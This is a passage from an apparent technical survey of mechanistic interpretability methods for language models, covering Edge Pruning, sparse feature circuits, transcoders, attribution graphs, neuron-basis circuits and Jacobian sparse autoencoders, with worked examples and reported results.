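Subnetwork probing as they adapted it masks whole nodes. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, put a mask on every edge instead. Their goal is the set of edges C whose predictions have the lowest average KL divergence from the full model's, subject to C leaving out at least a chosen fraction of the edges. Each node i receives the sum, over all earlier nodes j, of

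z · (j's output on the original prompt) + (1 − z) · (j's output on the corrupted prompt),

where z is the mask on the edge from j to i. If the two outputs are 10 and 2 and the mask is 0.7, the edge delivers 7.6. Because every node now receives its own blend, a single running total is no longer enough. The program has to store each earlier output separately, which takes more memory.

The training loss is

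KL divergence + λ₁(t − s) + λ₂(t − s)²,

where s is the fraction of edges removed so far and t is the target. Bhaskar and colleagues raise t gradually during training. They also adjust λ₁ and λ₂ in the direction that increases the loss, which keeps up the pressure while s lags behind. With edge masks alone, training tended to get stuck with too many edges left, so they added a mask for each node that can remove all its outgoing edges together. At the end they round every mask to 0 or 1.

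Learning masks still leaves the choice between A and B arbitrary in the OR example. If A's mask is z₁ and B's is z₂, the gate outputs the smaller of 1 and z₁ + z₂. The predictions stay perfect as long as the two masks add up to at least 1, and the penalty pushes the sum down to 1. The loss is the same whichever parent keeps its edge, so the result depends on the starting values and the noise in training, whereas in ACDC it depended on the order of the search.

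On simple tasks, such as IOI with a single sentence template, Edge Pruning was only slightly better than ACDC and EAP, and only for very small circuits. Its advantage was much larger on IOI with 30 templates, where its circuit matched one from ACDC in divergence and logit difference with 2.65 times fewer edges. Bhaskar and colleagues also ran the three methods on increasing numbers of IOI prompts, removing 96.6% of the edges each time. The table gives the KL divergence, where lower is better, and the running time on one GPU.

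| Method | 200 prompts | 400 prompts | 100,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.92 (5.2 hours) | 0.88 (11.3 hours) | too slow to run |
| EAP | 3.47 (21 seconds) | 3.66 (43 seconds) | 3.78 (3.4 hours) |
| Edge Pruning | 0.25 (46 minutes) | 0.22 (49 minutes) | 0.20 (51 minutes) |

They estimate that random guessing between the two names would give a divergence of 0.69, so only Edge Pruning found a useful circuit at this size. They suspect ACDC and EAP do well on simpler tasks because judging each edge separately is enough for them.

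EAP's poor result in this table doesn't contradict the earlier result in its favour, because Syed and colleagues measured agreement with known circuits, while this table measures agreement with the model's outputs. Other comparisons of outputs are also mixed. Bayat Makou and colleagues report that the version of EAP with averaged gradients has the best average performance on the MIB benchmark. On their own copying task, however, its circuits recovered only 2–15% of the model's accuracy in all but the smallest model, compared with 79–99% for ACDC circuits of the same size. They note that ranking edges independently can leave parts of a circuit disconnected.

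Besides comparing outputs, Bhaskar and colleagues took four of their circuits and removed each edge in turn, once from the circuit and once from the full model. Every edge whose removal affected the model also had an effect in the circuit, and the sizes of the effects were closely correlated. Removing some edges had a small effect in the circuit but none in the model, as we'd expect if the search had left out their backups. This is a limited version of the completeness test that Wang and colleagues proposed, since it removes only one edge at a time.

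### A circuit in a 13-billion-parameter model

Bhaskar and colleagues then applied Edge Pruning to Code Llama-13B, a model over 100 times the size of GPT-2 small. The task was to evaluate expressions such as "((not False) and False) or (False and True)". They extracted one circuit using prompts with an instruction and another using prompts with three solved examples. Each search took about 35 hours on 32 H100 GPUs.

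| Subgraph | Edges | Accuracy with instruction | Accuracy with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 3,872,820 | 82.00% | 89.25% |
| Instruction circuit | 1,041 | 79.25% | 74.50% |
| Examples circuit | 1,464 | 75.75% | 87.25% |
| Edges in both circuits | 653 | 72.50% | 68.25% |

The two circuits share 653 edges, over 1,700 times as many as expected by chance, and each works fairly well on the other's prompts. Bhaskar and colleagues infer that much of the same mechanism operates in both settings. But accuracy drops when each circuit is run on the other's prompts, by 11.5 points for the examples circuit, so part of each circuit appears to be specific to its own prompts.

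Comparing accuracy can make a circuit look closer to the model than it is. On its own kind of prompt, the instruction circuit is only 2.75 points less accurate than the full model, but it gives a different answer from the model on 10% of prompts. It must get some of those prompts right where the model gets them wrong, and an explanation of the model should reproduce its mistakes as well.

A circuit of 1,041 edges is also hard to interpret. In the examples circuit, Bhaskar and colleagues described a head in layer 8 that attends from "and" or "or" to what stands before it, and a head in layer 10 that attends from the next term back to the operator and reads the first head's result. They suggested that the pair computes the value of the expression, perhaps by estimating the value of a nested part and checking it later, but they did not test this. They also cautioned that a circuit can match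 the model's outputs perfectly and still misrepresent its computation.

### Many small circuits for one task

Repeated searches for a task's circuit can find different edges, whereas they should converge if the task had a single smallest circuit. Bhaskar and colleagues ran Edge Pruning on GPT-2 small with 12 random seeds for each of three tasks. The resulting circuits were nearly equal in size and in divergence from the model. But when they compared pairs of circuits, the edges in both made up only about 50–70% of the edges in either.

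Bayat Makou and colleagues measured this variation in their copying circuits, which they extracted with ACDC from five Pythia models. Each prompt consists of five random words, a target word, ten more random words, and the first five again, after which the model should produce the target. They drew the words from one of four frequency bands, ranging from rare to common, or from a mixture of all four. For each band and the mixture, they generated three sets of prompts and used each set to extract a circuit, with the same τ for all circuits in a given model.

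In the largest model, with 1.4 billion parameters, two circuits from the same band shared on average 38.5% of their combined edges, compared with 36.6% for circuits from different bands. In the smallest model, the figures were 79.5% and 76.3%. Word frequency therefore affects which edges survive, but the effect is much smaller than the variation between searches within a band.

Circuits from the same band nevertheless worked about equally well on each other's prompts. When Bayat Makou and colleagues tested a circuit on a different set of prompts from its own band, its average accuracy in each model was 99.0% to 101.7% of its accuracy on the original set.

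In the largest model, adding the edges unique to one band to the edges that appeared under all five conditions raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on that band's prompts and by 73.3 points on the others. Adding the same number of random edges raised accuracy by one point. The edges unique to a band therefore improve accuracy, but almost none of the gain is specific to that band. They aren't indispensable either, because the edges that most of the circuits share work well without them.

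The 2.3-point advantage on a band's own prompts was statistically significant, and the other models showed similar small gaps. The advantage disappeared when Bayat Makou and colleagues switched from resample to zero ablation, so they conclude it probably came from the ablation method. This check is weak for the three largest models because their circuits scored close to zero under zero ablation, whatever edges they contained.

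In the largest model, circuits from the rarer bands reached 92.1% accuracy on common words, while circuits from the more common bands reached only 71.7% on rare words. This gap may reflect circuit size rather than specialisation, because the circuits for rare words were larger and contained most of the edges of the others. On a second task, making a verb agree with its subject, the circuits for rare words were not consistently larger, and in four of the five models the circuits for common words did better on rare words than the reverse.

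To check that these tests could have detected specialisation, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue in the prompt: copy a word from the prompt, or ignore the prompt and recall a memorised pair. Ablations confirmed that the two rules used different components in six of these models. The same circuit discovery procedure then found circuits that differed in function as well as structure.

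They conclude that the search draws from a set of interchangeable subgraphs. Many edges are dispensable one at a time because the computation can take another route, and small differences between prompts determine which ACDC deletes first. They also cite Méloux and colleagues, who listed every possible circuit in small networks trained on Boolean functions and often found several that made no errors. That number grew rapidly with network size.

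The minimal-subgraph criterion therefore doesn't identify a unique circuit. Bayat Makou and colleagues suggest repeating the search and keeping the edges that appear in most of the results, which raised accuracy by about five points in their experiments. This takes a lot of compute, as their extraction pipeline used about 736 GPU-hours.

### What a score leaves switched on

Researchers can miss these differences if they test a circuit less finely than they searched for it. Suppose a head sends its output to 50 later nodes, and the search keeps only one of those edges. An edge-level test corrupts the values sent along the other 49. Many studies instead use what Bayat Makou and colleagues call a source-level test, which leaves all 50 intact because the head belongs to the circuit.

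In the largest model, the edges common to all five conditions reached only about 12% accuracy in the edge-level test but about 97% in the source-level test. In the smallest model, the gap was 22 percentage points. An incomplete set of edges can therefore pass as a nearly perfect circuit in the source-level test, because that test puts back much of what the search removed.

The nodes in the edge-level test are entire attention heads and MLP layers, so an edge transmits everything one component sends to another. Two circuits with the same edges could therefore use different features inside those components, and Bayat Makou and colleagues did not test for specialisation at the level of features.

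## Circuits whose nodes are sparse features

Researchers need nodes smaller than an attention head or an MLP layer to see which features a circuit uses. In 2024 and 2025, several groups used the latents of sparse autoencoders and transcoders as nodes. They still selected the edges after training, by scoring the connections and keeping the strongest.

### SAE latents as nodes

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, trained SAEs on the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream at each layer of Pythia-70M, a model with 70 million parameters. Each SAE splits an activation x into

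x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b + ε,

where fᵢ is the activity of latent i, vᵢ is its direction, b is a constant and ε is whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct, here 1–15% of the variance. With ε included, the two sides are exactly equal, so Marks and colleagues could treat the latents and the errors as parts of the model itself. A node in their graph is one latent, or one error vector, at one token position.

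They scored nodes on pairs of prompts such as "The teacher" and "The teachers", using the log probability of "are" minus that of "is". A node's effect is the change in this difference when the node takes its value from the other prompt. They estimated the effects from gradients at ten points between the two values, because a single gradient underestimated the effects in the earliest layers. They discarded nodes whose effects were below a threshold, then estimated the effect of each edge in a similar way and applied a second threshold.

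On four kinds of subject–verb agreement, fewer than 100 nodes recovered most of the model's task performance. When Marks and colleagues ran the same search on individual coordinates of the activations, which they call neurons, they needed about 1,500 to recover half of the performance. They measured both kinds of circuit from layer 2 onwards, because latents in the earliest layers respond to specific words, and the search and test prompts used different words.

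The node count understates the size of the circuits. An error node is an entire vector that can contain many features, so Marks and colleagues concede that it isn't comparable to a neuron. Performance dropped severely when they removed the residual stream's error nodes.

To get a circuit small enough to label by hand, they raised the threshold until 86 nodes remained. The task was to continue prompts such as "The athlete that the managers like", where the next verb must agree with "athlete". In one route through the circuit, latents detect whether the subject is singular or plural and promote matching verbs. In the other, latents that detect the boundaries of the relative clause help carry this information to the end of the clause. The explanation is easy to follow, but the 86 nodes recovered only 21% of the task performance.

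Small nodes also help with editing a model. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to identify people's professions from data in which gender predicted profession perfectly. They then inspected the latents in its circuit and ablated those that seemed irrelevant to profession. On balanced data, accuracy on profession rose from 61.9% to 88.5%, and the classifier's agreement with gender fell from 87.4% to 54.0%, close to chance.

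### Transcoders and connections that hold on every input

An edge in these circuits describes how one latent affects another only on the prompts used to score it. Thousands of neurons lie between a latent before an MLP layer and a latent after it, and which of them respond depends on the rest of the input. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a latent for Polish surnames that activates a later latent on one prompt. Patching on that prompt doesn't show whether English surnames would also activate the later latent, or whether the Polish surname latent sometimes fails to activate it.

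They avoided the problem by replacing the MLP layer with a transcoder. It has the same form as an SAE and the same penalty on active latents, but it reads the MLP layer's input, and training pushes its output towards what the MLP layer would have produced. The only nonlinear step now happens inside each latent, so the route from one latent to the next is linear. At a single token position, latent i contributes

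zᵢ · (dᵢ · eⱼ)

to the input of latent j in a later layer. Here zᵢ is the activity of latent i, dᵢ is the decoder vector that it adds to the residual stream, and eⱼ is the encoder vector with which latent j reads from the stream. Their dot product is a virtual weight. If it is 0.5 and latent i has activity 4, the contribution is 2. On a prompt where latent i is off, the contribution is zero, but the virtual weight is still 0.5. The formula thus separates the part of a connection that varies with the prompt from the part that doesn't. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) reports parallel work that also makes the graph linear along these routes, so that researchers can compute a node's effect without approximation.

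To find a circuit, Dunefsky and colleagues choose a latent and a prompt, calculate how much each earlier latent contributes to the chosen one, keep the latents that contribute most, and repeat the process for each of them. They then merge the resulting paths into a graph. Paths can also run through attention heads, but the method takes each head's attention pattern as given.

They tested how much they could learn from the connections by interpreting latents without reading any text that activated them. For one latent in GPT-2 small, they traced the circuit back to semicolons, years, an opening bracket and surnames. They guessed that the latent fires on semicolons in citations such as "(Vaswani et al. 2017; Elhage et al. 2021)", and the texts that activated it most confirmed this.

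They also revisited the Greater-Than task, in which the model must complete a year. They ranked the latents and the neurons of one MLP layer by how much their activity varied across 100 prompts, then switched off all but the top few. With fewer than 24 units, the latents preserved more of the model's performance than the neurons did. Adding the 24th latent sharply reduced performance. That latent raises the scores of all years about equally, which Dunefsky and colleagues suggest may explain the drop. Even the full transcoder did not match the original layer's performance.

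### Attribution graphs

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) extended this method to whole models, including Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. It used a cross-layer transcoder (CLT). Each CLT latent reads from the residual stream at one layer and writes to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one, with a separate decoder vector for each. The CLT estimates an MLP layer's output by summing what the latents at that layer and all earlier ones write to it.

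A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) shortens circuits because models often strengthen the same feature over several layers, and a CLT can represent such a feature once. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders gave a path of seven Copenhagen latents in a row, whereas the CLT represented them all in layer 1. The average path from input to output fell from 3.7 steps to 2.3 with the CLT. But in the ordinary transcoders' graph, latents for Copenhagen and Denmark also reinforced each other, and the CLT's graph omits this. If the original model also has this mutual reinforcement, the CLT's shorter account is unfaithful.

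When the largest CLT replaced all the MLP layers in an 18-layer test model, the model predicted the same next token as before on 50% of prompts, in a sample that excluded the easiest ones. This mismatch is too large for explaining individual answers, so for each prompt they study, Ameisen and colleagues add the CLT's errors back in and fix the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their values in the original run. These corrections make the outputs match exactly, so the match is not evidence that the mechanism is the same.

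An attribution graph describes this corrected model on one prompt. Its nodes are the active latents at each token position, the input tokens, the errors and the likely output tokens. The edge from node s to node t is the activity of s multiplied by the total weight of all linear routes from s to t, including routes through the fixed attention heads. A latent's incoming edges add up to its input, apart from any constant term, and the latent is active if that input exceeds a threshold. The graph shows what information the heads move between tokens but not why the heads attend to those tokens.

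Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so Ameisen and colleagues rank the nodes by their influence on the output. They take the absolute value of each edge and rescale every node's incoming edges to sum to 1. A path's strength is the product of its edges, and a node's influence is the sum of the strengths of all its paths to the output. Suppose the output gets 0.6 of its input from node P and 0.4 from node Q, and node R supplies half of P's input and a quarter of Q's. R's influence is then 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.4.

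Keeping only the most influential nodes typically removes about nine-tenths of the nodes and causes a 20% drop in the share of behaviour explained. The remaining graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. Ameisen and colleagues then group similar latents by hand and draw a much simpler diagram. They do not measure how much of the behaviour these diagrams explain, because they deliberately leave out necessary but uninteresting parts.

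For "calc: 36+59=", the diagram has separate routes for the last digit and the approximate size of the sum. When Ameisen and colleagues reversed the activity of the latents for a number ending in 6, Haiku answered 98 instead of 95, as if the last digits were 9 and 9. By the same reasoning, reversing the latents for the 9 should have given 92, as if the last digits were 6 and 6, but Haiku answered 91.

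In a broader test, they ablated latents in the original model and measured the effects on later latents, which had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence calculated from the graph. They also applied the same disturbance to the original and corrected models and compared the responses. One layer later, the changes pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. An attribution graph is therefore a hypothesis that researchers still have to test on the original model. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations have since replicated and extended the method.

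### Few active latents, many connections

A graph for one prompt leaves open how the latents interact in general. For that, Ameisen and colleagues examined the CLT's virtual weights. A CLT latent writes to several layers, so its virtual weight to a later latent adds up everything it has written by then:

V(s, t) = (sum of s's decoder vectors for the layers from s up to, but not including, t) · (t's encoder vector).

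On a given prompt, the edge from s to t at one token position is V(s, t) times the activity of s, plus whatever reaches t through attention heads.

The virtual weights were hard to interpret. When Ameisen and colleagues listed the strongest connections of a latent that promotes the names of games, many led to apparently unrelated latents. They attribute this to interference. Millions of latents write to and read from a residual stream with far fewer dimensions, so their vectors can't all be perpendicular, and almost every pair has some virtual weight. That weight can be large even if the two latents are never active together, in which case it doesn't affect what the model does.

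The five directions spaced 72 degrees apart, used earlier to illustrate superposition, show how this happens. Suppose five latents each write along one direction and five later latents each read along one. Only five connections are intended, but there are 25 virtual weights: five equal to 1, ten equal to 0.31 and ten equal to −0.81. If only one early latent is active at a time and each later latent subtracts 0.31 from its input, only the matching later latent switches on. The other 20 weights could then be zero without changing any output.

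Training an SAE or transcoder penalises active latents but not the connections between them. In this example, as few latents as possible are active. The largest CLT for the 18-layer model has 10 million latents. If they are spread evenly over the CLT's 17 layers, about 47 trillion pairs of latents have a virtual weight. On average, only 88 latents are active at a token, so fewer than 4,000 of those weights connect two latents that are both active there.

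One remedy is to combine each virtual weight with data on how often its two latents are active together. Ameisen and colleagues multiply the weight by the average activity of s, counting s as zero whenever t is off, and call the result the expected residual attribution. A variant that emphasizes cases where t is strongly active made many more of the game latent's connections interpretable. However, some connections with tiny virtual weights then ranked near the top, so the ranking depended heavily on which latents are active together. Both measures also handle inhibition badly, because the cases where s succeeds in keeping t off add nothing to the connection's score.

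### Counting the connections that help

Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, tested whether removing interference leaves a sparse network. They trained a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters, replaced its MLP layer with a transcoder of 4,096 latents, and wrote out every virtual weight between input tokens, positions, latents and output tokens. There were about 331 million virtual weights, because each pair has its own weight and routes through attention have a separate set for each of the four heads.

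Some of these weights are clearly interference. In "ACETYLCHOLINE", the model has to predict "E" after the token "IN", but the largest virtual weight from "IN" directly to the output promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever that weight affects the prediction, it makes the prediction worse. Such a weight can arise because the model has to fit 4,096 tokens into a residual stream of 256 dimensions.

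Turner and colleagues scored weights in two ways. A weight's effectiveness is an estimate of how much the model's predictions would change without it. For a weight w that feeds an output token directly, this is

½w² · average of s²p(1 − p),

where s is the activity of the weight's source and p is the probability of the output token. With s equal to 1, a weight of 2 to a token with probability 0.00001 scores about 0.00002. A weight of 0.5 to a token with probability 0.3 scores about 0.026, over a thousand times as much. The other score, helpfulness, is the average increase in the model's loss when the weight is removed. It is negative for a weight that does harm, and it is cheap to compute only for weights that feed the output tokens.

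They then pruned the weights in order from least to most effective. Loss is in nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. The original model's loss was 3.38 nats per token.

| Virtual weights removed | Virtual weights left | Increase in loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 182 million | 0.0001 |
| 70% | 99 million | 0.01 |
| 85% | 50 million | 0.07 |

Most virtual weights are therefore dispensable, but removing 85% of them still leaves about 17 times as many weights to interpret as the original model has parameters. When Turner and colleagues kept only 1%, roughly as many weights as the original model has, performance got much worse.

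A better scoring method may not help much. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% had positive average helpfulness, and the benefit was statistically clear for tens of percent of the sample. But Turner and colleagues estimate that 2.43% of the weights provide 90% of the total benefit, and 13.6% provide 99%. The smaller set would still contain about 8 million weights, and the estimate doesn't account for the effects of removing many weights together.

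They suspect the choice of nodes is the problem. If the model treats tokens partly by language or part of speech, for example, describing those groups might take far fewer connections than listing every token. Their transcoder also had several polysemantic latents, and the transformer's loss was still falling when training stopped, so a better-trained pair might give a different count. They also added the transcoder's own error back in throughout, so the loss figures don't include its effect.

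Researchers have also tried to make connections sparse during training. Jacobian SAEs penalise connections between latents on either side of an MLP layer, and another method trains a CLT together with a mask that limits which latents can connect.

### Circuits made of neurons

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, question whether researchers need learned latents to get small circuits. They argue that earlier comparisons used the wrong neurons. What Marks and colleagues called neurons included the entries of an MLP layer's output, each of which mixes all the values inside the layer. Arora and colleagues instead used the values inside the layer, before the second matrix multiplication. A nonlinear function acts on each of these values separately, which favors aligning features with individual neurons during training.

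They repeated the subject–verb agreement tests on Llama 3.1 8B, a much larger model, using 300 pairs of prompts to find each circuit and 40 to test it. Circuits made of these neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of MLP output coordinates, but somewhat larger than those made of SAE latents.

A different scoring method, RelP, closed the remaining gap. It holds attention patterns, normalisation factors and part of each neuron's nonlinearity at their values for the prompt, then takes a single gradient. Llama's neurons multiply two numbers, and scoring each number by multiplying it by its gradient would count the product twice. If the numbers are 3 and 4, each gets a score of 12, for a total of 24 instead of 12. RelP halves these scores to correct the total. With this method, about 200 neurons recovered nearly all of the task performance, and ablating them removed nearly all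 of it. Arora and colleagues found that neurons had the same advantage over MLP outputs in two Gemma 2 models and were also competitive with SAE latents.

They then reproduced a result from the companion paper to *Circuit Tracing*, using the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" The search returned 257 neurons. They picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing the activity of any group except "state" changed the model's top answer. For example, suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capital of another state. For most of 50 such questions, adjusting a single neuron made the model answer with the state instead of its capital.

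These results weaken the case for learned latents, since neurons need no extra training and leave no reconstruction error. Arora and colleagues also point out that Ameisen and colleagues ran their full tracing method only on neurons whose activity exceeded a cutoff. But a small circuit can consist of polysemantic parts. For example, the highest-scoring neuron at the last token in one of the agreement tasks responds positively to the English word "it" and negatively to various Russian nouns and pronouns.

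The 200 neurons are also consistent with the millions of helpful weights that Turner and colleagues counted, which include every connection that helps anywhere in the training data. Arora and colleagues were explaining only four sentence patterns, and their circuits contain only MLP neurons, with the attention layers left running.

The edges in the neuron circuits are far from sparse. Arora and colleagues ranked the edges between the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons and kept the strongest. They needed about 100,000 edges, or 100 per neuron, to recover just over 80% of the task performance.

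## Jacobian sparse autoencoders: a penalty on connections within one layer

*Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (Farnik, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) introduced a penalty on the connections across a single MLP layer. The method trains one SAE on the layer's input and another on its output, and the penalty pushes each output latent to depend on only a few input latents.

They compare the goal to readable code. A person can follow a Python function that takes five arguments, but not one that takes 32,000, even if every argument has a clear name.

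### The function between two sets of latents

Let x be the MLP layer's input and y = f(x) its output. The first SAE encodes x as latents sₓ and decodes them into a reconstruction x̂. The second does the same for y, with latents s_y and reconstruction ŷ. Both are TopK SAEs, which keep the k largest latents at each token and set the rest to zero, so the loss needs no separate penalty to keep the latents sparse. Farnik and colleagues mostly use k = 32.

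We can get from one set of latents to the other by decoding sₓ, running the MLP layer and encoding the result. Written as one function, with the steps in order from right to left, this is

f_s = e_y ∘ f ∘ dₓ ∘ τ_k.

Here τ_k keeps the k largest input latents, dₓ is the first SAE's decoder, f is the MLP layer with its weights frozen, and e_y is the second SAE's encoder. The Jacobian J of this function has an entry Jᵢⱼ for each pair of latents, which is the rate at which output latent i changes as input latent j changes. If Jᵢⱼ is 0.3, raising input latent j by 0.1 raises output latent i by about 0.03.

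Farnik and colleagues train both SAEs together to minimise

MSE(x, x̂) + MSE(y, ŷ) + (λ/k²) · Σᵢⱼ |Jᵢⱼ|.

The first two terms are the mean squared reconstruction errors. The third is the sum of the absolute values of the Jacobian's entries (its L1 norm), divided by the largest possible number of non-zero entries. When λ is zero, the loss trains two ordinary SAEs independently.

Farnik and colleagues rescale each decoder vector to length 1 after every training step. Without this constraint, training could lower the loss just by halving every output latent and doubling its decoder vector, which would halve every entry of J and leave ŷ unchanged.

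### The same reconstruction with fewer connections

A layer with two inputs and two outputs shows what the penalty adds. Leave out the nonlinear function, so that the layer just multiplies its input by

W = (1/√2) [[1, 1], [1, −1]].

W turns the input (3, 1) into (2.83, 1.41). If we first take the coordinates as the latents on both sides, reconstruction is perfect and the Jacobian is W. All four of its entries have absolute value 0.71, so each output latent depends on both input latents, and the L1 norm is 2.83.

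We can keep the input latents and rotate the output latents. The first output latent is now the component of y along (0.71, 0.71), and the second is the component along (0.71, −0.71). The output (2.83, 1.41) has latents 3 and 1, and decoding them gives 3 · (0.71, 0.71) + 1 · (0.71, −0.71), which is (2.83, 1.41) again. The new Jacobian, [[1, 0], [0, 1]], has an L1 norm of 2, and each output latent now depends on only one input latent.

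Both descriptions reconstruct the output perfectly with two active latents, so the loss of an ordinary TopK SAE is the same for both. The L1 term is smaller for the second. A penalty on the squares of the entries wouldn't distinguish them, because the squares add up to 2 in both cases.

### Why training stays affordable

An SAE for a small language model may have about 32,000 latents. The Jacobian between two such SAEs has about a billion entries per token, or a trillion for a batch of 1,000 tokens. Farnik and colleagues avoid computing nearly all of these entries because only k latents per token are active in each SAE.

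The entries for inactive output latents are zero, since a tiny change to the input leaves those latents off. Raising an inactive input latent would change x̂ and could therefore change the output, but it would also create a state with k + 1 active latents, which the first SAE can never produce. For this reason, f_s begins with τ_k. This step doesn't change sₓ, which already has at most k active latents, but it makes the derivative with respect to each inactive input latent zero. Only a k × k block can then be non-zero. With k = 32, this block has 1,024 entries, about a million times fewer than the full matrix.

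Automatic differentiation would still need k backward passes to fill the block. For MLP layers like those of GPT-2, Farnik and colleagues derived a direct formula:

J_active = (E_y W₂) · diag(φ′(z)) · (W₁ Dₓ).

Dₓ holds the decoder vectors of the active input latents, and E_y the encoder vectors of the active output latents. W₁ and W₂ are the MLP layer's two matrices, and φ′(z) is the slope of each neuron's nonlinear function at its current input. Each entry of the Jacobian is a sum over all neurons, and each neuron contributes a product of three numbers. For example, if an input latent raises a neuron's input by 2 per unit, the neuron's slope is 0.5, and the neuron's output raises the output latent by 0.1 per unit, the neuron contributes 2 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.1.

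Training a pair of Jacobian SAEs (JSAEs) for Pythia-70M on 100 million tokens with one GPU took 72 minutes on average, and training one standard SAE took 33 minutes. Two standard SAEs would take 66 minutes at that rate, so the penalty adds only about 6 minutes.

### What the penalty costs

Farnik and colleagues ran their experiments on Pythia models with 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. Their main example is layer 15 of the largest model, with SAEs that have 64 latents for every dimension of the activation. The method does not force Jacobian entries between active latents to be exactly zero, so they counted the entries with absolute values above small thresholds such as 0.01. Over 10 million tokens, the JSAEs had far fewer entries above these thresholds than a pair of standard SAEs.

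A count like this can mislead because an L1 penalty also shrinks entries. For example, halving the entries of a Jacobian with values 0.4, 0.015, 0.015 and 0.015 reduces the number above 0.01 from four to one, although the pattern of connections is the same. Farnik and colleagues therefore compared several norms on Pythia-70M. The L1 and L2 norms fell, while norms that depend mainly on the largest entries stayed roughly constant. All the norms would have fallen at about the same rate if all the entries had simply shrunk by a similar factor, so most of the effect was real sparsity.

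The penalty's strength, λ, controls the tradeoff between a sparse Jacobian and accurate reconstruction. With a small λ, the SAEs behave like standard ones. Above 1, every measure of reconstruction quality deteriorates. At intermediate values, Farnik and colleagues found settings that made the Jacobian much sparser and increased the model's loss only slightly when reconstructions replaced the original activations. The best value was about 0.5 for Pythia-410M and about 1 for Pythia-70M.

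Almost all of the deterioration occurs in the output SAE, and the paper leaves explaining this to future work. Its plots of the trade-off average the loss scores of the two SAEs, which makes the damage to the output SAE look smaller than it is.

The latents were about as interpretable as those of standard SAEs. Farnik and colleagues measured this by having a language model write an explanation of each latent, then having a model judge from the explanation whether highlighted words in a text activated it. The penalty did no obvious harm by this measure, but the scores are weak evidence that the latents reflect what the transformer has learned, because ordinary SAEs score about as well on transformers with random weights as on trained ones. The paper mentions this earlier finding, by Heap and colleagues.

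Farnik and colleagues also looked at texts for pairs of latents with a strong connection. Both latents in one pair respond to the token before "'t" in contractions such as "didn't". Another pair responds to "non-", and a third responds weakly to parts of German names. They found the pairs generally interpretable, but considered the problem subtle and left a proper study for later. The two latents in each of these examples respond to almost the same text, so the connection shows a feature passing through the layer more than a new one being computed from several others. A commenter on *[PAPER] Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, one researcher's post announcing the work, wanted a clear gain on some measure of interpretability or a compelling example. The researcher agreed that this would strengthen the paper.

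### Slopes and larger changes

Each Jacobian entry is a derivative, so it describes the effect of a tiny change. Two latents with an entry near zero could still have a strong connection that only a larger change would reveal. To check, Farnik and colleagues subtracted 1 from an input latent, a large change given that the median active value was 2.5, and recorded how much an output latent moved. If the relation is a straight line with slope 0.2, for example, the output latent should move by 0.2. In layer 15 of Pythia-410M, the size of the output latent's change nearly matched the size of the Jacobian entry for 97.7% of 10 million pairs.

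The match is this good because most of the relations are linear. In a sample of 10,000, Farnik and colleagues classified 88% as linear and another 10% as flat up to some point and linear after a jump. JSAEs had a noticeably higher proportion of linear relations than standard SAEs.

The exceptions matter even though they are few, because the penalty treats these pairs as nearly unconnected. In a similar test on Pythia-70M, 2.1% of pairs, or about 22 of the 1,024 active pairs at a token, had a Jacobian entry near zero but a large change in the output latent when 1 was subtracted from the input latent. In most of these pairs, the input latent was just above a jump in the relation, so the subtraction moved it below the jump and the output latent dropped to zero. The TopK step can cause such jumps because it switches a latent off as soon as k others exceed it. These tests covered only pairs of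 active latents, so the 97.7% figure also doesn't measure how often a larger change would switch on a latent that was off.

If an output latent depends on few input latents, its row of the Jacobian is sparse, but a sparse Jacobian doesn't guarantee few dependencies. Farnik and colleagues acknowledge this but consider Jacobian sparsity a good approximation for MLP layers.

### Circuits without a chosen task

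Farnik and colleagues call ACDC and its successors "supervised" because a researcher has to choose a task first. They argue that nobody can work through every task a language model performs, so reverse-engineering a whole model requires a method that finds sparse structure without a researcher specifying what to look for. They train JSAEs on general text, with no task or score, and describe them as a first step towards such a method. To their knowledge, no automated circuit search had made the computation inside an MLP layer sparse.

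An edge in an ACDC circuit matters on the chosen prompts, whereas a JSAE edge is a large entry in the Jacobian, regardless of which behaviour it contributes to. The JSAE graph can therefore contain connections for tasks no researcher has thought of. The minimal-subgraph criterion doesn't apply, because there is no chosen task on which a subgraph must preserve the model's behaviour.

JSAEs don't require a task, but their results still depend on the researcher's choices. The training text determines which connections the penalty applies to, k fixes how many latents can be active, and λ sets how much reconstruction error is acceptable for a sparser graph. JSAEs also don't identify the connections a model uses for a particular task, which is what ACDC was built to do. A researcher studying how GPT-2 small completes the sentence about Mary and John would still have to find the relevant connections,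 and most of the known circuit for that task consists of attention heads, which JSAEs don't cover.

The connections also vary from token to token, because the slopes φ′(z) depend on the input. For Pythia-410M, the median pair had an average entry size of 0.0007, and the median standard deviation of a pair's entries was 0.0003. The penalty encourages few strong connections at each token, but different tokens can use different connections, so the layer could still have many strong connections across all text.

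In the post, the researcher speculates that if no description of a model has sparse connections, people will probably never understand the model, because each part would make sense only in relation to tens of thousands of others. On this view, JSAEs test whether a sparse description exists, and the results suggest that one does for MLP layers.

### Whose computation becomes sparse?

Another commenter objected that the method makes the autoencoders' computation sparse, when the goal should be to make the language model's computation sparse, and asked why researchers shouldn't simply prune the model's weights.

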